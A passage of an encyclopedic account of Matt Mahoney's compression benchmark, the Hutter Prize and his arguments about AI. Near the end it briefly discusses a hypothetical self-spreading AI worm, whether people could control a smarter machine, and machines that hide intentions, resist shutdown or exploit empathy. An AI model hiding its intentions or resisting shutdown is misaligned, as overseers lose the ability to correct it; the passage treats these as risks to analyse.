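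The Hutter Prize has stricter rules than the benchmark. A program has to finish in about 50 hours on ordinary hardware with less than 10 GB of memory, which rules out nncp and cmix. The prize also counts the compressor in the total, which is why fx2-cmix's total is about 440,000 bytes larger in the prize's records than in Mahoney's table.

Interest in the prize rose sharply in 2026. In August, *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026) introduced a tool to help the judges, partly because entries were arriving at 30 times the previous rate. At least some entries still build on Mahoney's work. *cmix-obias*, for example, traces its lineage through fx2-cmix and cmix to PAQ.

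### Neural networks in the ranking

The top five programs in the March 2026 table all use neural networks, and three rely on one as their main predictor. Fabrice Bellard's nncp shows how quickly such programs improved. His first version, in 2019, used an LSTM, a network that reads text one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. It scored 125.8 million bytes. He switched to a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2021, and by 2023 had reduced the total by 15%.

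Some of the progress probably came from reordering the text rather than from better models of language. Knoll started cmix in 2014 from PAQ8 code, and adding an LSTM in 2016 improved its score by about 1%. The score improved by nearly 4% in 2021, after he borrowed ideas from recent prize entries, including putting similar articles next to each other before compressing. The compressed size of enwik8 hardly changed in that version, so most of the saving probably came from reordering the articles in enwik9.

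In *The Hutter Prize*, a set of lecture slides, Fraser (2026) asks whether the winners are learning grammar and meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting. Fraser suspects that recent entries are overfitted to enwik9 but that PAQ8 is not. The paq8px developers did not design it for this file, so its result of 125 million bytes is a better guide to how it would do on other text.

The rules also exclude most of the language models people now use, because the benchmark would count their pretrained weights as part of the decompressor. Tacconelli (2026) compressed enwik8 to about 11.7 million bytes with a pretrained model, well below nncp's 14.9 million, but the model's weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the original file. The model may also have seen Wikipedia during training. Tacconelli therefore tested it on a document published after the training cutoff, and it needed only 0.72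 bits per byte, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

Most of the neural programs in the ranking avoid storing weights by learning from enwik9 as they compress it, and again as they decompress it. One of them, tufazip, by He, does this with a transformer of 163 million parameters. Stored at two bytes each, the parameters would take 326 MB, about three times the size of the whole compressed file.

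Unlike nncp, tufazip starts with pretrained weights. They come from a smaller model, compressed to 4.33 MB, whose two layers initialize all twelve layers of the full model. Even with the 4.33 MB counted in its score, tufazip beat nncp by almost 2 million bytes. It takes about a week to compress or decompress the file on two Nvidia B200 processors.

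## Arguments about artificial intelligence, from the mailing lists to 2025

Mahoney's benchmark is based on his claim that a machine can pass the Turing test if it predicts text well enough. He first published the claim in July 1999, in a one-page poster for an artificial intelligence conference. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Mahoney considered text prediction the stricter test.

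### From prediction to conversation

He set out the argument in more detail in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006). Every string of text *s*, including a whole dialogue, has some probability P(*s*) of occurring in human communication. Nobody can write these probabilities down, but people must know them implicitly, since their speech and writing follow them by definition. Now suppose that a machine could compute P(*s*) for any string. When the judge asks a question *q*, the machine can find the probability of each answer *a*:

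P(a|q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where *qa* is the question followed by the answer. If one dialogue in 1,000 begins with a certain question, and one in 1,250 begins with that question and the answer "blue", then the probability of "blue" is 0.8. The machine says "blue" 80% of the time, just as people do, and the judge has nothing to go on.

This version assumes that the judge and the human contestant have the same P, and that the judge notices unlikely answers. Mahoney argues that dropping either assumption helps the machine. If people differ, the judge has to allow for normal variation, and if the judge overlooks an odd answer, it doesn't count against the machine.

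One objection is that people pass the Turing test easily but are very bad at compressing text. Mahoney replies that people are good at the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses red are". They fail at the easy part, which is computing exactly the same probabilities for compression and decompression, because a brain, unlike a computer, is too noisy to repeat a calculation exactly.

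The argument works for a perfect model, which nobody has, and doesn't show that each improvement in prediction brings a machine closer to human conversation. A model may lose only a few bits by getting one digit of an answer wrong, even if that digit is the most important part of the answer. A perfect model of human text would also reproduce human errors, so it would be better at imitating a person than at giving correct answers.

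### How large a model would it take?

Mahoney's abandoned dissertation tried to estimate how much memory a machine would need to model natural language. Turing had guessed, without explaining why, that a machine would need 10⁹ bits to pass his test. In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, the summary of a proposal that Florida Tech accepted on December 1, 1999, Mahoney compared over 30 published language models by size and by how well they predicted text. He took the compressed size of a model's training text as the minimum memory the model needed. For example, a model trained on 10⁸ characters that compress to 2 bits each needs at least 2 × 10⁸ bits.

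He then extended the trend to human performance. Claude Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of a text and estimated from the results that written English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney concluded that a model would reach that range with 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ bits, in agreement with Turing. He acknowledged that the trend was hard to see because the models came from many different developers, and that Shannon's range was wide. He planned to fix the first problem by building one model in stages, starting with characters and then adding words, meaning and grammar. He finished the character stage, which became his neural network compressor of 2000.

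The estimate now looks low. Llama 3.1, one of the first models to pass a controlled Turing test, has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at two bytes each. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), thousands of times more text than Mahoney's upper figure. But he was estimating a minimum, and people learn a language from far less text than Llama did. By 2008 he had raised his guess for a practical language model to at least 10¹² bits, much closer to Llama's size.

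Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported the Turing test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Llama 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. This is good evidence for Mahoney's claim, because both successful models learned mainly by predicting text. However, their developers also trained them on human feedback, so the result doesn't test prediction alone. Both models also fell below 50% when they weren't instructed to play a particular kind of person.

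Results on Mahoney's own benchmark are harder to interpret because nobody has measured how well people predict its text, enwik9, and some of the markup in it is very easy to predict. The top programs cannot hold a conversation, but they now compress enwik9 to less than the roughly 1 bit per character that Mahoney estimated for human prediction of plain English.

Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts text by its perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per word. On a given text, perplexity therefore ranks models exactly as compression does. But prediction can't be the only measure of what a model can do. In Jones and Bergen's test, changing only a model's instructions changed whether judges usually took it for a person, although the model itself, and therefore its perplexity on a standard text, stayed the same.

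### The mailing lists

Mahoney argued about AI mostly on two mailing lists. One was SL4, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had founded to discuss the far future of technology. The other, the AGI list, was for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Many of them hoped that a small team could build one with the right design. Mahoney kept asking them for definitions, experiments and costs.

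In 2019, Mahoney reviewed the record of OpenCog, an AGI project led by Ben Goertzel. The project's 2011 timeline had put "full-on human level AGI" in 2019–2021, and Mahoney pointed out that OpenCog's main parts had never worked together or gone beyond toy problems. Goertzel admitted that funding and progress had fallen short but stood by the design. He noted that neural networks had also gone decades without the funding their inventors wanted.

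Mahoney has a seat on the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with dangers from new technology. Its entry on him lists his two research interests as compression and the social impact of AI, but doesn't mention any work he did for the board.

### Autobliss and the measurement of pain

In 2007 Mahoney wrote autobliss, a tiny program that learns a simple logic function from rewards and punishments. He offered it as a challenge to anyone who infers pain from behavior. People conclude that an animal feels pain because it learns to avoid whatever hurt it, and autobliss also learns to avoid the outputs it is punished for.

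On the AGI list that December, he proposed a way to measure how much pain or pleasure a learner could feel. If a signal of strength *R* changes an agent from state S₁ to state S₂, then

|R| ≤ K(S₂|S₁)

where K(S₂|S₁) is the number of bits needed to describe the change. Mahoney thought this fitted common experience. A patient under anesthesia feels nothing and remembers nothing, while children learn faster than adults and react more strongly to pain. A person can learn about 10⁹ bits and autobliss about 100, so he put its experience at 10⁻⁷ of a human's.

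Another member of the list called this absurd. The member argued that a number that changes behavior is not an emotion, and that one might as well say every plus or minus sign in a calculation causes pleasure or pain. Emotions, in this member's view, belong to a self with a body and hormones. In the message the member was criticizing, Mahoney had described his proposal as a measure of reinforcement for people, animals and machines, and had said that he made no moral claim about hurting animals or programs.

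His formula also gives only an upper limit on pain, so it can't show that autobliss feels any. Saving a gigabyte of random data to a disk changes billions of bits, presumably without causing any suffering.

Conversely, if learning from punishment is a reason to care about animals, it may also be a reason to care about programs that learn in similar ways. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) assumes that AI systems might someday have experiences such as pain. He uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning to explore how designers could consider the quality of those experiences as well as performance.

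### Self-improving programs

Many people on the lists expected AI to improve itself until it far surpassed humans. The mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, and so on (quoted in Yampolskiy 2015, a survey of self-improving software).

In June 2008 Mahoney asked the SL4 mailing list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI). His post, *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), did not count evolution, in which an outside test selects the winners, or any agent that receives outside advice. He argued that people might be able to understand their own design, since evolution had produced brains that can learn 10⁹ bits but are built from only 10⁷ bits of genetic information. He also gave the counterargument that an agent that could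 reliably recognize a smarter agent would already be that smart.

Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on AI safety at Oxford, offered what he called a "crude simplistic model", in which agents with artificial handicaps improve themselves. He also argued that there are approximate ways to measure intelligence above the human level, but admitted that nobody knew whether what worked for very simple agents would work for something as intelligent as a person.

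Mahoney (2008) replied that handicapped agents could only regain the intelligence their designer had taken away. He added that having an agent win an election or make a hit film would not test for superhuman intelligence either, because the voters or filmgoers who judge the result are collectively smarter than any individual. He then tried to build a better model from problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. An agent could make a modified copy of itself and play chess against it, and the loser would die, but progress would stop once the agents had solved chess. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid that limit, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and people believed it was hard because so many had failed at it.

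Chess turned out to be a good example for the other side of the argument. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, surpassed the best existing chess program within a day. Mahoney would call this machine learning rather than self-improvement, since the designers chose the goal and AlphaZero did not redesign its own learning method. It still improved greatly without human examples.

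In September 2008 Mahoney announced a "rather trivial" self-improving program and a draft paper defining the idea. If such a program gets no outside information, its gains are limited, because its *n*th version can be reproduced from the first version and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write. After a million rounds of improvement, the program can contain only about 20 bits of information that it didn't have at the start. It can therefore improve its results while adding almost no information, which may explain why Mahoney has summarized his work in two apparently contradictory ways. On the AGI list he said he had shown that self-improvement in a closed environment is impossible, and in his essay *The Future of AI* (2025) he says he showed that even very simple programs can improve themselves.

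Denis (2008), an SL4 member who gave only that name, objected that program and data do not really differ. A computer keeps both in the same memory, so a program that rewrites itself does nothing that an ordinary program couldn't do by changing its data. Mahoney agreed and conceded that, under his definition, a self-improving program was the same as any program that had a goal and would do better at it with more time. He still wanted to count books on how to write books as self-improvement and to exclude evolution and human education, but could not say how to express the difference mathematically.

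In October Denis suggested treating self-improvement as solving the same problems with less time and memory. This points to the main weakness in Mahoney's argument, which puts a limit on information but barely covers speed. A program that finds a much faster way to do the same work may gain no information and still become far more useful or dangerous.

Mahoney never concluded that self-improving software was safe. In another post he described a worm that understands software, breaks into computers across the internet and spreads altered copies of itself. The internet would serve as an outside test of the copies, because only the successful ones would survive. By 2019 he was arguing that the threshold for self-improvement is the intelligence of a whole civilization, about 7 billion times that of one person, and that civilization had already crossed it. Goertzel called this threshold an upper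 limit and said that a machine designed for the purpose might need much less intelligence.

### A distributed design for AGI

In 2008, Mahoney proposed building AGI as a network of many specialized programs and people that share a distributed search index. A user would write a message without choosing a recipient, and the network would pass it to whichever program or person could best answer it. The design did not need a self-improving program. It grew out of his 1998 master's thesis, in which he found that such an index could run efficiently.

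In a July 2011 discussion, Mahoney explained how this might work. Each computer, or peer, would exchange signed and dated messages in ordinary language, learn which subjects its neighbors covered, and forward messages accordingly. Peers would compete for reputation because a trusted peer could charge for a higher place in its rankings. Mahoney compared writing the software to designing the first version of the web, which took one person six weeks. Other people would supply the knowledge and the computers.

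Abram Demski, another participant, doubted that similarity was a good guide to relevance, because someone who posts a message may want a few expert replies rather than hundreds of similar posts. Mahoney agreed and left the problem to reputation and the market. Demski also asked how the system would stop large companies from dominating it. Mahoney said these companies would still have better reputations but would lose the advantage of holding the largest copy of the internet.

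He also claimed that a message would soon reach everyone if each peer forwarded it to two others at random. But if each peer forwards a message only once, about a fifth of a large network never receives it. Smarter routing might fix this, but it requires peers to understand the messages, which is the AI problem the network was meant to solve.

The P2P Foundation's *P2P AGI* cites the design as an alternative to letting one organization control AGI. Mahoney worries about such control more now than he did in 2008, when his main concerns were performance and reliability. In the 2025 essay he says that it is too late for his proposal and that he fears a few billionaires controlling what people see online.

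### The cost of automating work

In 2013 Mahoney estimated that automating human labor would cost $1 quadrillion, or $10¹⁵. Most of that was for collecting 10⁹ bits of knowledge from each person, as fast as people can speak or type. Mahoney repeats the total in 2025 without the arithmetic, but figures he used elsewhere give a similar result. He put speech at 150 words a minute, English at about 1 bit per character, and average pay worldwide at $10,000 a year, or about $5 an hour. At six characters per word, including the space, a person conveys 900 bits a minute:

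10⁹ bits ÷ 900 bits per minute ≈ 18,500 hours per person

18,500 hours × 7.2 billion people × $5 per hour ≈ $670 trillion

Each person would have to talk for nine years of full-time work.

The figure of 10⁹ bits comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who estimated human long-term memory in 1986 from rates of learning and forgetting. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* allows for up to 100 billion bits of learned information in a brain, which would make the cost 100 times higher. The assumption that everyone's knowledge has to be collected separately is more doubtful, because people share most of what they know, including their language, and much of it is already in writing. If only 1% of each person's knowledge were new, collecting it would cost about $7 trillion.

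Goertzel made a related objection in 2019, arguing that AI could learn by reading the web, so nobody would have to dictate the knowledge to it. Language models have since learned this way. Mahoney's estimate makes more sense for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as what an experienced employee knows about a particular customer or machine. He also stressed that his estimate was for several billion human-level intelligences, and that a single one would cost much less.

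Current spending is far below $1 quadrillion, which is about 25,000 times Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing, based on the nearly $10 billion that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives for the third quarter of 2026. US wages for tasks within AI's current abilities total $8.46 trillion a year, or 59% of the country's wage bill, according to *the biggest bet in history*. The hardware would have to earn $667 billion a year, about 8% of those wages, to cover its depreciation and a 15% return. If AI can do a modest share of this work, automation is costing far less than Mahoney expected.

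Mahoney suggests that his high estimate may now be obvious, because AI had "yet to put a dent in the job market" after three years. That was a fair description of total US employment in 2025, but some groups already showed signs of an effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs.

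Mahoney expects the long-run effect on workers to be good, because earlier machines made goods cheaper and left people with money to spend on other things, which created new jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that AGI could be different because it could do the new jobs too. If something essential, such as land, remained scarce, adding ever more machine workers would lower the value of each worker's labor, possibly below what a person needs to live. Mahoney doesn't answer this argument in his essay, although he predicts there that robots will do nearly all human work.

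### The 2025 essay

He worries about a different danger. "Artificial intelligence will kill us by giving us everything we want," he writes at the start of the essay. He expects most people to live alone with robotic pets and lovers, watch entertainment made only for them, and lose the ability to communicate with others. He also expects them to stop having children, and the world's population to peak at 9 billion around mid-century and then fall rapidly. He apologizes for his "tiny contribution" to this future. He does not predict extinction, since a minority that rejects modern technology may keep having children.

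Mahoney offers no data for this forecast. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak later and higher, at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Birth rates have been falling since the 1960s, long before chatbots, so AI could at most speed up a decline that has other causes.

He says that he and others "focused on the wrong risks" when they worried about a machine that would surpass human intelligence and then rapidly improve itself. He argues that there is no single threshold to cross, because computers have long been smarter than people on some tests and worse on others. But a machine doesn't have to be better at everything to be dangerous. Skill at programming, planning and persuasion might be enough, and the worm he once described needed only programming skill.

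Mahoney still keeps one part of the older theory, that people could not control a more intelligent machine because control requires prediction and the ability to predict is a measure of intelligence. But control doesn't require predicting everything a machine does. The owner of a chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will probably win, and can turn it off. People can also check some work they could not have done themselves, as Mahoney recognized in 2008 when he looked for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. These methods may fail against a machine that hides its intentions or resists being turned off, so his worry is reasonable even if the general rule is too strong.

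He also opposes rights for AI, however conscious it seems. He warns that a machine with rights could exploit human empathy to get what its owner programmed it to want. He therefore approves of chatbots that deny having feelings, though a programmed denial is no better evidence about whether they have feelings than a programmed claim. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have argued for giving advanced AI systems some basic rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, partly for the sake of human safety. They reason that an AI with something to lose would gain more from cooperating with people than from fighting them. Their argument depends on the AI having its own goals, while Mahoney worries that it would serve its owner's.
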